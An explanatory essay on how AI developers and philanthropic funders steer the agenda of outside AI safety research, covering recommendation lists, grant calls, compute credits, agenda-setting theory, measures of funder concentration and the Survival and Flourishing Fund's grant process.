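# How AI developers and funders influence the agenda of outside AI safety research

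## The lists, grant calls and programmes that guide outside researchers

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its makers intend. Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, have their own safety teams. The best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Outside research" is safety research by people who don't work for a developer, including academics, staff of research nonprofits, fellows on short programmes and people who work alone.

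Outside researchers face constraints that a developer's staff mostly avoid. They usually use the leading closed models through a paid interface and cannot inspect the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Their experiments also need compute (time on specialised chips). Anthropic gives the research fellows it hosts about $15,000 a month for compute alone. Funding is also short-term. Under Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a grant for a single project would typically last between six months and two years.

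Someone who can afford one substantial project before having to apply again has good reason to find out first which problems other people think worth solving. Developers have an obvious claim to know. Anthropic (2026) restated its long-held view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and if that is right, people without such contact need somebody to tell them what it reveals. (It is also a convenient view for a company that controls the contact.)

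AI developers and funders guide outside researchers in four ways. A recommendation list names problems its author would like others to study, but comes without funding. A grant call invites applications for money and usually names preferred topics. A grant in kind provides model credits or compute instead of cash. A funder can also decide what should be built, then find and pay someone to build it without an open call.

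### Anthropic's recommendation list

Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in January 2025. The team said it often meets researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but struggle to identify work they could do today that "AI developers will find useful" for the safety of future systems. To help them, team members listed open problems they thought important and sorted them into categories.

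The categories cover most of the technical field as Anthropic sees it. Some entries are about measuring how capable a model is, how well aligned it is, and what goes on inside it when it produces an answer. Others are about AI control, which means using enough monitoring and safeguards that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Still others cover scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. The team also included resistance to deliberate attacks, the removal of dangerous knowledge from trained models, and the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

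Anthropic described the list as a "tasting menu" and said that it was neither coordinating nor funding work on the items. It wrote that it wanted to see progress on many of them but lacked the capacity to pursue them itself. Listing problems that a developer is not working on could widen the range of research more than listing its current interests, which might only add to work already under way.

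Anthropic's list includes both topics it studies itself and gaps in existing research. Anthropic acknowledged that it does research in some of the areas, and by April 2026 its Alignment Science blog had carried studies on three of the listed topics: whether models' written reasoning is faithful, classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The team occasionally flagged a gap. For instance, it suggested searching automatically for inputs that a strong model understands and a weak one does not, and said it knew of no work on that problem. But it did not systematically mark which topics it was leaving to others.

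Anthropic has not replaced the list with a similar one. The blog's index, which runs to July 2026, includes no successor, and in December 2025 Anthropic was still referring fellowship applicants to the January document for more detail on its interests. The research agenda Anthropic published in May 2026 for its Anthropic Institute instead covers jobs, economic growth, security threats, AI's effects on society and the automation of research. For its Residency, a paid programme for senior people from other technical fields with a November 2026 deadline, Anthropic (2026) promised that its own researchers would outline problems and match them to each resident's background.

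The list came without funding, but a later Canadian grant call for alignment research, CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025), links to it and to project proposals from Redwood Research, an outside nonprofit. Applicants for Canadian funds may therefore start from an American developer's list. It is unclear how much the link influenced CIFAR's reviewers.

### Credits from Thinking Machines

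In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab accompanied its research suggestions with an offer of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company had recently released two such models of its own, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

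Its suggested topics follow from that decision. One is to fine-tune a model on defensive cybersecurity skills and measure how much the training helps attackers as well as defenders. Another is to find safeguards that still work after someone deliberately tries to train them away. The company also wants to know when narrow training on one bad behaviour spreads into general misbehaviour, and how to estimate the most harm a determined user could do with an openly released model.

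Thinking Machines called the list "non-exhaustive on purpose" and invited any safety project that more credits would speed up. Although the company appears open to any safety topic, offering support as credits still favours some kinds of research. Tinker credits pay for fine-tuning runs but not salaries, and they would be of little use to someone working on a mathematical theory of alignment.

### Open Philanthropy's $40 million call

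Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with much more available if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters, including attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, experiments on deceptive behaviour, methods for reading a model's internals, and theoretical work on why models generalise as they do.

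The funder said the directions were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant as a ranking by objective importance. It expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas but would give priority to proposals inside them. It marked eight of the areas as favourites and three as topics for which it would set a high bar.

Evaluators judge proposals better in fields they know, so a bias like this one is sensible, but it means the boundary of the list depends partly on whom the funder has hired. The funder also draws on knowledge its evaluators don't already have. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for fellowships with the funder's technical team, mentions that fellows may write a section of a future call, which usually involves a long literature review and gathering opinions from many people outside the organisation.

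To apply, researchers initially needed only a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. Those invited to continue submitted a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, a short video call would probably resolve any remaining questions. Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could fund anything from access to commercial models to a new professor's laboratory or a new institute.

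In its call, Open Philanthropy let researchers with defined interests go straight to the areas that suited them. It told newcomers, and anyone open to several areas, to start with its own account of the dangers: AI agents near human level that develop goals in conflict with their users', and later systems far beyond human level. It also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these concerns, and advised people torn between areas to pick a favourite. The call therefore had the most potential to influence researchers who did not yet have an agenda, meaning a research programme with its own view of the problem and of what would count as progress.

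Other parts of the call count against that reading. In the launch post, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, Open Philanthropy urged people to apply even if they were unsure their project fitted, and said it wanted to learn how much demand there was for funding. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the original text of the call, also directed readers to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the British government.

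It is hard to say how much the $40 million call finally spent, or on what. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says the call "helped" the organisation's technical safety giving more than triple in a year, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants. Those figures cover the whole technical programme, and Berger does not give separate ones for the call. If the call spent exactly its planned budget, it would account for a little over a third of the $111 million increase, but it may have spent a good deal more. For an earlier and smaller call, Open Philanthropy published the total, $15,700,072, and sorted the recipients by research direction, so readers can see where the money went.

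Applications closed on 15 April 2025, with a grace period until July for late and revised ones. No new call had replaced it by July 2026. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, remains online with a notice that some content may be outdated. Coefficient Giving still takes applications for "capacity-building", which covers training, events and media, but in January 2026 it closed a separate call on AI governance, the study of laws, policies and institutions for AI. Its *Request for Proposals* for that field explains that staff would spend more of their time "proactively identifying and addressing gaps".

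### Grants that the funder seeks out

A May 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how staff identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder to supply it and help the founder start quickly. Its examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. According to the post, the teams moved towards this work because they had not received good applications to fill important gaps, even though it takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

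Coefficient Giving says that part of its job is to help create organisations it thinks should exist but do not. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) introduces Project Tailwind, a way to find and fund people who might found ambitious safety organisations, including staff now at frontier AI companies. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving does not say who approached whom.

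Under a grant call, researchers write the proposals and the funder chooses among them, whereas here the funder helps with the first draft. The difference is one of degree, since even unsolicited proposals involve "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator", according to the recruiting post. In the letter, Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warns against the "strategic funder" who claims to have all the answers and slots grantees into a plan "almost like subcontractors". The organisation previously tended to fund whatever met a cost-effectiveness threshold, which left more of the strategy to applicants. Berger wants to keep some of that openness while taking more initiative, and expects the balance to vary by field.

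### The other funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest source of philanthropic money for this research but not the only one. The other main funders are these:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, largely through rounds in which part-time recommenders assess applications.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds of its own, and finds most of its grantees through its own research.
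- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, favours academic work; under its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, projects run for one to three years.
- The Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, pools public, corporate and philanthropic money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI; UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the first round and announced 60 grantees.
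- The AI Safety Fund operates under the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that developers founded; Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes projects on cyberattacks by AI agents.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, supports work on model safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity, among other causes.

One organisation may draw on several of these at once. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its main supporters for 2025 included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. It argued that having several funders helps it stay independent. Developers also give money directly, including for work outside technical safety. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, Cailin O'Connor (2026) asks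 what the social sciences would give up by accepting the $200 million that Anthropic is offering them.

Critics object to these arrangements on three grounds. The first is homogenisation, in which shared lists and funders lead outside researchers to pursue a narrower range of agendas than they otherwise would. The second is channelling, in which outside research shifts towards topics that serve a developer's own commercial or hiring needs. The third is crowding out, in which support for favoured agendas draws people, money or standing away from others.

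## What agenda-setting power is and how it could be detected

All three charges depend on a developer or funder being able to change what other people study. Agenda-setting power is that ability, and it includes being able to keep people from studying some questions. A funder may have this power without using it, or use it without noticing, so it helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking at any grants.

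### Where the idea comes from

In the mid-twentieth century, political scientists disagreed about how to determine who holds power in a community. Pluralists watched open disputes and noted who got their way. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never come up for decision. *Lukes on power* (2010), an online essay about the theorist Steven Lukes, quotes their definition, under which a person or group has power to the extent that it "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts", whether consciously or not.

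Counting grants, like watching open disputes, misses influence that stops people from raising an idea at all. A rejected proposal leaves a record with the funder, but a researcher who reads a list of preferred topics and decides not to apply leaves none. A funder can have this effect without intending it. Open Philanthropy's stated preference for areas its evaluators knew could have discouraged people with unfamiliar ideas, although a stated preference is easier to challenge than an unstated one.

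Lukes went further, counting it as power when the powerful shape people's wants so that those people willingly act against their own basic interests. A newcomer who learns AI safety from one funder's reading list might come to believe sincerely that the funder's favourite problems matter most, and would report no pressure if asked. This kind of influence is very hard to test for, because good arguments also produce sincere belief. If a critic treats all agreement as a sign of influence, no evidence could prove the critic wrong. Researchers could test for it more fairly by comparing people who learned the field from one agenda's supporters with similar people who heard the best case for several agendas. If both groups ended up with the same priorities, there would be little reason to suspect that their teachers had shaped those priorities.

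### Undone science

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) applied this kind of thinking to research. It uses the term "undone science" for work that social movements or other civil society groups think would benefit the public, but that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Most unanswered questions in any field are not undone science, because no identifiable group is asking for the answers.

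One of their cases concerns industrial chemicals containing chlorine around North America's Great Lakes. Regulators assessed these chemicals one at a time. Environmental campaigners objected that there were at least tens of thousands of them, counting by-products and breakdown products, and that nobody could ever assess them all. They wanted regulators to treat the whole class as dangerous and industry to develop alternatives without chlorine. Both sides favoured more research but disagreed about which research was worth doing, and the existing regulations made questions about individual chemicals look like the normal ones. Someone who doubts that testing AI models one by one can ever show that they are safe could make a similar complaint about AI safety, however well funded the tests were.

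In another of the cases, on "forbidden knowledge", scientists from many disciplines described how they decide what not to study. Some avoid a subject because outside groups, such as animal rights organisations, pressure them directly. Frickel and colleagues conclude that a field's agenda can therefore shift while its funding hardly changes.

The concept is limited as evidence because a topic that a dissenter considers neglected may be one that a funder has examined and, perhaps rightly, found unpromising. Frickel and colleagues also describe the pull of research towards the interests of elites as "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and some work needs no grant. In Louisiana, for example, people living near industrial plants sampled the air with their own devices instead of waiting for officials to change their methods. In AI safety, a salaried mathematician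 has comparable freedom, but a researcher who needs to inspect the inside of a closed frontier model depends on its developer for access.

### Information, coordination and selection

Taken literally, the definition of agenda-setting power is too broad, because anyone who publishes a surprising result changes what others study. Critics object to changes that depend on something the developer or funder controls, such as money or jobs, and that researchers would not make based on the reasons alone. Three ordinary activities can be mistaken for this kind of power.

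- **Information** changes a researcher's mind about what is important or feasible, and would do so whoever supplied it.
- **Coordination** helps people who already agree on a goal to divide up the work or settle on a common test. They would accept any sensible list.
- **Selection** means choosing people who already do the work the funder wants. Nobody changes topic.

Three hypothetical researchers read the same grant call, which lists preferred topics. Ana, who studies how to supervise strong models, learns from the call that a method she relies on fails with recent models. She reproduces the failure herself and drops her old project to find out why it happens. The call changed her work by giving her information, since she would have done the same if a student had reported the failure on a blog.

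Ben wants to work on the theory of bargaining between AI agents. The call for proposals favours experiments on deception, so he rewrites his proposal to have the agents deceive one another and adds several months of experiments that he does not think are the best use of his time. This is agenda-setting power. The case would be much weaker if Ben changed only the title and summary and still did the bargaining work, because the call would then have had little effect on his research.

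Carla has spent three years building monitors for models' internal activity. A funder's call for proposals lists that topic, she submits the plan she already had, and the funder pays for it. The grant has not changed her agenda, but it may still affect the field, for example by letting her stay in it when researchers with other interests have to leave. Later sections return to this selection effect.

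Real cases are less clear-cut than these. If Ana had been unable to reproduce the failure, she might have believed the report because it came from a developer. That could be reasonable, since a developer has seen things that she has not, but others could not check whether her trust was justified. Developers also choose what to disclose, so a list could be accurate in every entry and still steer people by leaving out facts that would have pointed them elsewhere.

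### The counterfactual test

The way to separate these cases is to compare the research that people do with a call in place and the research they would have done without it. For each topic,

effect of the call = research with the call − research without it.

Doing this for every topic gives the difference between the actual portfolio and one that nobody can observe. Grant totals describe only part of the actual portfolio. Suppose a funder supports 20 researchers to work on monitoring AI models. The grant total is the same in each row below, but the effect depends on what the researchers would otherwise have done.

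| Without the call, the 20 would have | Change in people on monitoring | Change in people on theory | Change in the whole field |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| worked on monitoring anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| worked on theory | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| left AI safety | +20 | 0 | +20 |

Only the middle row shows crowding out, because fewer people work on theory as a result of the support for monitoring. In the bottom row, theory's share of the field falls, but the number of people working on it does not. A shift would count as channelling only if the topics that gained also served a developer. Homogenisation can be seen only across the whole portfolio, so no single row could establish it, and whether a narrower range of topics is worse is a separate question.

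This is why the 2025 jump in Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants cannot settle the argument. The money could have kept projects going, changed their direction, or paid for work that would have gone ahead anyway.

People who disagree about a funding call's influence may also be comparing it with different alternatives. If the alternative is no call and no money, almost any funder will appear to have enlarged the field. Comparing the call with the same money and no preferred topics isolates the effect of the guidance. Funders tend to defend themselves with the first comparison, while critics of shared lists usually need the second to make their case.

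At least one funder, the US National Cancer Institute, has tried to measure part of the effect. In August 2011 it released two calls for grant applications based on 24 research questions. Analysts had already counted the existing papers and grants on the candidate questions. Once applications arrived, they used automated text comparison to score each one for its relevance and its "focus shift", or change of direction.

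On scores like these, Carla's application would show high relevance and little shift. Ana's and Ben's would both show high relevance and a large shift, although only Ben gave way to the funder. Their choices after the grant ends might distinguish them, since Ana has a reason to continue and Ben has a reason to go back to bargaining.

Open Philanthropy could do a similar exercise by comparing the expressions of interest from its 2025 call with the full proposals that followed. This would show how much projects changed after contact with the funder. It would miss any changes people made to their ideas before submitting an expression of interest, and everyone who decided not to submit one.

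### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

The best measurement of how readily scientists change their research topics to get funding comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The NIH holds open competitions for any research within its broad mission. It also issues targeted calls, with money set aside for a particular subject, such as new technology for studying the microbes that live in the human body.

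If scientists could change topic without difficulty, they would keep applying to any targeted call that offered better prospects than the open competitions until the advantage disappeared. If changing topic is difficult, some of the advantage will remain, because too few scientists will think the move worthwhile. Researchers can estimate the difficulty by comparing the remaining advantage with how far applicants had to move.

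To measure how far scientists would have to move from their earlier work, Myers used an algorithm that compares the wording of their papers with the wording of the call, giving more weight to shared topics that are rare. The main analysis covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the average chance of applying was roughly 1 in 1,800. Myers estimated how much that chance rose when the call was more similar to the scientist's past work or offered more money. He also accounted for competition, because a larger sum attracts more rivals, which reduces how much the offer is worth to each of them.

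Myers found that scientists would need about four times the expected funding to take a project one standard deviation less similar to their previous work. A standard deviation is a common measure of spread, and here it amounts to a modest change of subject. In one of Myers's illustrations, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need that increase to work next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, a project of average similarity, instead of a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, which is closer to the earlier work. An earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the amount as an extra $1 million a year.

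Similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the budget. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity affected whether scientists applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. So a targeted call in medicine seems to attract mostly people like Carla and fewer like Ben. Myers also found that such calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

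The fourfold figure may be too high even for medicine. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which suggests that scientists already tend to like those subjects less. Some of the apparent cost of changing subjects could therefore reflect dislike of the new subject.

It may take less money to get AI safety researchers to change topics than medical scientists. The field is young, and many people in it have little earlier work to abandon, whereas the NIH applicants whose later output Myers studied had, on average, won their first major grant about eight years before. Medical researchers may also own a piece of equipment that cost more than $100,000, while someone who switches between kinds of language model experiments can often keep the same code and rent the same chips. Perhaps most importantly, medical scientists who dislike a targeted call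 can enter the NIH's open competitions, but AI safety researchers who dislike Coefficient Giving's priorities have no other philanthropic funder of the same size to turn to, and only a few developers to work for.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker response. Someone who entered the field out of worry about one particular danger may refuse to work on another for any realistic sum, and a good programmer who turns down a grant can earn a high salary elsewhere. Changing topic can also harm the quality or reception of the work. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes an analysis of 26 million papers in which just over 7% of papers by veterans of a discipline were among the top 5% by citations, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The further researchers moved from their previous work, the worse their papers did. It is unclear how much of this applies to AI safety, which has so few veterans.

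Summarizing these differences in a single number would be overconfident, and the two groups probably need separate estimates. Newcomers are likely to respond much more strongly than the scientists Myers studied, while established specialists may respond no more strongly. A survey could help test this. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) inferred how productive researchers believe they are from what they would pay for the things their work requires. AI safety researchers could similarly say how much extra funding or compute would persuade them to take up a named topic, although people don't always do what they say they would do for money.

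### Four routes of influence

Developers and funders can move researchers through money, access to models, status and jobs. These would leave different traces.

If money influences which topics researchers choose, proposals should move towards a call's topics when it opens, and at least some grantees should drop those topics when the funding ends. Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would show how a grant affects later work, but it would miss any changes both groups made to fit the call before applying. Another approach is to compare topics, as Myers did with medical subject terms that had appeared in a targeted call and terms that had not. Someone could do the same with Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, ideally comparing them with areas that its staff considered and left out. Otherwise, growth in a listed area might only mean that the funder had spotted a trend.

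**Access** matters most for topics whose experiments need a developer's cooperation. If access shapes the agenda, work on those topics should grow when a developer opens up a model or gives out credits, and shrink when it withdraws either, while theoretical work stays about the same. One test would be to compare recipients of Thinking Machines' Tinker credits with similar applicants who were turned down. The comparison could show whether recipients do more fine-tuning research afterwards, and what other work they give up to make time for it.

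Anthropic's 2025 list came with no money, so it is a good case for studying the effect of status. A topic may gain standing with reviewers and students because a famous laboratory has recommended it. If status matters, even professors with secure salaries and no wish to work for Anthropic should respond somewhat to the list, and they should respond less to similar suggestions from an unknown author. Researchers could test this cheaply by asking other researchers to rate the importance of the same problem with and without the developer's name. Any difference would need careful interpretation, because readers may reasonably take the name as a sign that the author has relevant knowledge.

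Comparing people who hope to join a developer with people who don't could help show whether **jobs** influence which topics people study. If both groups take up a topic at the same rate, it may have become more important or easier to study. If mainly job seekers take it up, and do so after developers advertise for skills in it, hiring is the more likely cause.

The routes are hard to separate when one organisation controls several of them. Anthropic publishes recommendations, gives its fellows compute and employs researchers, so a fellow who picks a problem from its list could be responding to the recommendation, the compute, the prospect of a job or a good argument for the problem. The most informative people to study would be those who receive one benefit without the others, such as a tenured professor who accepts free model credits and doesn't intend to leave the university.

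## Concentration of money and of judgement

Outside researchers can ignore a funder's priorities if someone else will pay for their work. A funder's influence over what people study therefore depends on its share of the money and on whether other funders think differently. A researcher with an unpopular idea has little more chance of funding from ten donors who follow the same adviser than from a single donor, but may have a much better chance if a single donor lets ten independent judges make the decisions.

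### Counting the money

Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding range from under a quarter to nearly three quarters. The most recent figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a platform where people post grant proposals publicly. For 2025 it lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving, or 72% of the listed total, and about $157 million from seven other funders combined. The largest of the seven were Longview Philanthropy ($60 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF ($35 million), and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit ($30 million).

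Its share falls to 54% in Manifund's forecast for 2026, even though its giving rises to about $1 billion. The main reason is that the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, may give $250 million, and Longview may give $200 million.

Manifund's table leaves out governments. A separate dataset of itemised grants, covering 2005 to June 2026, includes them and totals $763.6 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, gave $176.8 million, or only 23%. The UK AI Security Institute gave about $159 million, SFF $144 million and ARIA, a British government research agency, $74 million. In this dataset, government funding overtakes philanthropic funding around 2023.

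Governments have clearly become major funders, but this dataset can't establish that they give more than philanthropists do. It contains 79 grants, whereas Coefficient Giving made 232 in 2025 alone by Manifund's count. Several of the government entries are budgets for whole programmes, such as Canada's CAD$50 million over five years, and the British figure includes £100 million for an institute that employs its own researchers. The $176.8 million listed for Open Philanthropy is supposed to cover more than a decade, but it is less than half of what the organisation gave in 2025.

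Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who studies tech culture, that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt is mainly interested in political influence, and she has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a moratorium on it. Her total is relevant to who pays for campaigning, but it is weak evidence of who steers research.

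The widest count of funding is Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026. By November it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. Manifund says that AI does most of the sorting by cause and may make mistakes, and that the totals for funders who don't report their donations are best guesses. Trace itemises only 9% of an estimated $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to make quick grants.

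*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, provides a rough check on these totals. It estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion by mid-2026, and cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving, the charity's main funder, supplied "well over 50%" of funding through 2024.

| Count | Period | Governments included | Total | Coefficient Giving's share |
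|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Manifund, bulletin | 2025 | no | $566 million | 72% |
| Manifund, bulletin | 2026, expected | no | $1.85 billion | 54% |
| Itemised grants | 2005 to June 2026 | yes | $764 million | 23% |
| 80,000 Hours | all years to mid-2026 | no | under $5 billion | over 50% (to 2024) |

### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of AI safety funding differ mostly because they include different things, as Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures show. The $157 million in its chief executive's letter covers technical safety alone. Its public grants database shows $324.3 million for the fund that covers AI as a whole, which also pays for policy work and training. The organisation has said it committed $351 million across technical safety, security and field-building. Manifund's total is $409 million because it adds a second fund, for global catastrophic risks more generally.

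The smallest of these figures is the most relevant to research agendas. Nobody has published a matching figure for every other funder, so it isn't possible to calculate what share of outside technical research Coefficient Giving pays for. That share could be higher or lower than its share of the whole field.

Adding up published entries can also miss recent grants. Coefficient Giving's database did not yet include a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, or more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years.

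Forecasts and pledges are even less reliable. Manifund lists $1 billion for Coefficient Giving in 2026, but this is Coefficient's planned spending on catastrophic risks, and some of it may go to risks other than AI. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. By late September, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out only about $200 million. By November, it still hadn't published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which includes safety.

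The funders' totals also exclude what developers spend on their own safety staff. That is right for a study of outside research, but it makes philanthropists look more dominant in the whole field than they are. The totals leave out support in kind as well. Nvidia, the chip company, has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years, which Manifund mentions but does not include in the table.

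### How many funders is that, in effect?

Economists often measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results. The same can be done for funders. If *s* stands for a funder's share of the money, then

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

and 1/*H* is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration. Two equal funders give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and 1/0.5 = 2. If one of the two supplied 90% of the money, *H* would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which is close to having a single funder.

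In Manifund's 2025 figures, the squares of the eight funders' shares add up to 0.54, the same concentration as fewer than two equal funders would give. Coefficient Giving contributes 0.72² ≈ 0.52 of that total. The other seven together add about 0.02, because squaring makes small shares much smaller. The same sum for the itemised grants is 0.15, equivalent to between six and seven equal funders.

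| Figures used | *H* | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manifund, 2025 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Manifund, 2026 expected | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Itemised grants, 2005 to June 2026 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| The same, with fuller totals for Coefficient Giving | 0.33 | 3.0 |

The last row corrects the most obvious fault in the itemised grants, which is that they undercount Open Philanthropy's money. It replaces the $176.8 million with Open Philanthropy's annual totals up to 2024, which add up to about $304.5 million, plus the $409 million for 2025. The result is rough, since the annual totals mostly cover technical safety and the 2025 figure covers much more. Still, even with governments included, most of the apparent variety disappears once the largest funder's money is counted more fully. Funding seems about as concentrated as it would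 be with two or three equal funders, rather than six or seven.

Many of these funders don't take applications, although the index assumes that anyone can apply to any of them. Longview, Macroscopic, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Astralis, a foundation that works mainly in Europe and Asia, find nearly all their grantees themselves. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't take applications for safety work. According to Manifund, six funders accept general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving's remaining open calls are only for particular purposes.

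This matters more than the overall index to a researcher with an unusual agenda and no contacts. SFF and Lightcone Commons account for more than three quarters of the $142 million, and Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, gives to both. The index also treats funders' fortunes as unrelated, but Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of Moskovitz's wealth and much of Tallinn's depend on AI.

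### Many donors, one adviser

Suppose Coefficient Giving handled $100 million from a single donor. Measured by donor, *H* would be 1. If that donor cut back to $50 million and ten new donors each paid $5 million into the same fund, *H* would fall to 0.275. But if the same staff still chose the grants, an applicant they had turned down would be no better off.

Coefficient Giving has been moving towards such arrangements. When it changed its name, it reorganised its giving into 13 themed funds that several donors can join. A month earlier, it wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that in AI safety it usually advised donors on their separate giving instead of pooling their money. Its partnerships team was then advising more than 20 individual donors and offering them custom portfolios of recommended grants. It has since hired a managing director to expand its advice to major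 philanthropists.

The donors share an adviser but don't necessarily make the same grants. Coefficient Giving fits its recommendations to each donor's interests, and it refers opportunities to other donors when Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, has declined them. Some projects may therefore get money only because the adviser has more than one client, though they still need the adviser's approval.

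Longview and Astralis raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Astralis pools money from "well over a dozen donors", none of them dominant, so its funding is among the least concentrated in the field. But a single team of about 12 people runs it, so applicants still depend on one team's judgement.

Coefficient Giving has more variety inside it than a single row in a table suggests. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on its AI teams. 80,000 Hours says even junior grantmakers are expected to form their own views and decide what to support, usually with approval from senior colleagues. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, as saying that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in a first year and might move more than $100 million. SFF recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants in all of 2025, so a single new employee at Coefficient Giving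 could have about as much to give away as the whole of SFF did that year.

However, grantmakers' freedom depends on their donors. 80,000 Hours warns that donors may override grantmakers' decisions or rule out some of their favourite projects. It notes that Good Ventures has already stopped funding some causes that Coefficient Giving's staff worked on.

### One donor, many judges

Until 2026 Tallinn was SFF's only donor, but SFF's recommenders choose most of the grants through a procedure called the S-process.

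Applicants first ask for a "speculation grant". About 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these quick grants. Receiving one guarantees a place in the next main round, and more than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one. An applicant therefore needs to win over only one speculator, which should help unusual ideas.

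Recommenders then study the applications. In 2026 there were twelve recommenders, divided among three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. Each recommender estimates how valuable further money would be to each applicant, with the value falling as the applicant receives more. Software uses these estimates to simulate the recommenders spending in turn, each taking into account what the others have already given. The donors decide how much weight each recommender gets and make the final decision on the grants.

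The way the judgements are combined matters as much as the number of judges. For example, three recommenders might have $900,000 to divide between two applicants. All three give a conventional project 7 out of 10, while an unconventional one gets 10 from one recommender and 2 from each of the others. If the fund averages the scores, the conventional project wins by 7 to 4.7 and the unconventional one may get nothing. If each recommender controls $300,000, the one who gave the unconventional project 10 can fund it with $300,000 whatever the other two think. The S-process is closer to the second arrangement, but Manifund reports that $10.4 million of the 2026 recommendations came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which, judging by its name, represents the average view.

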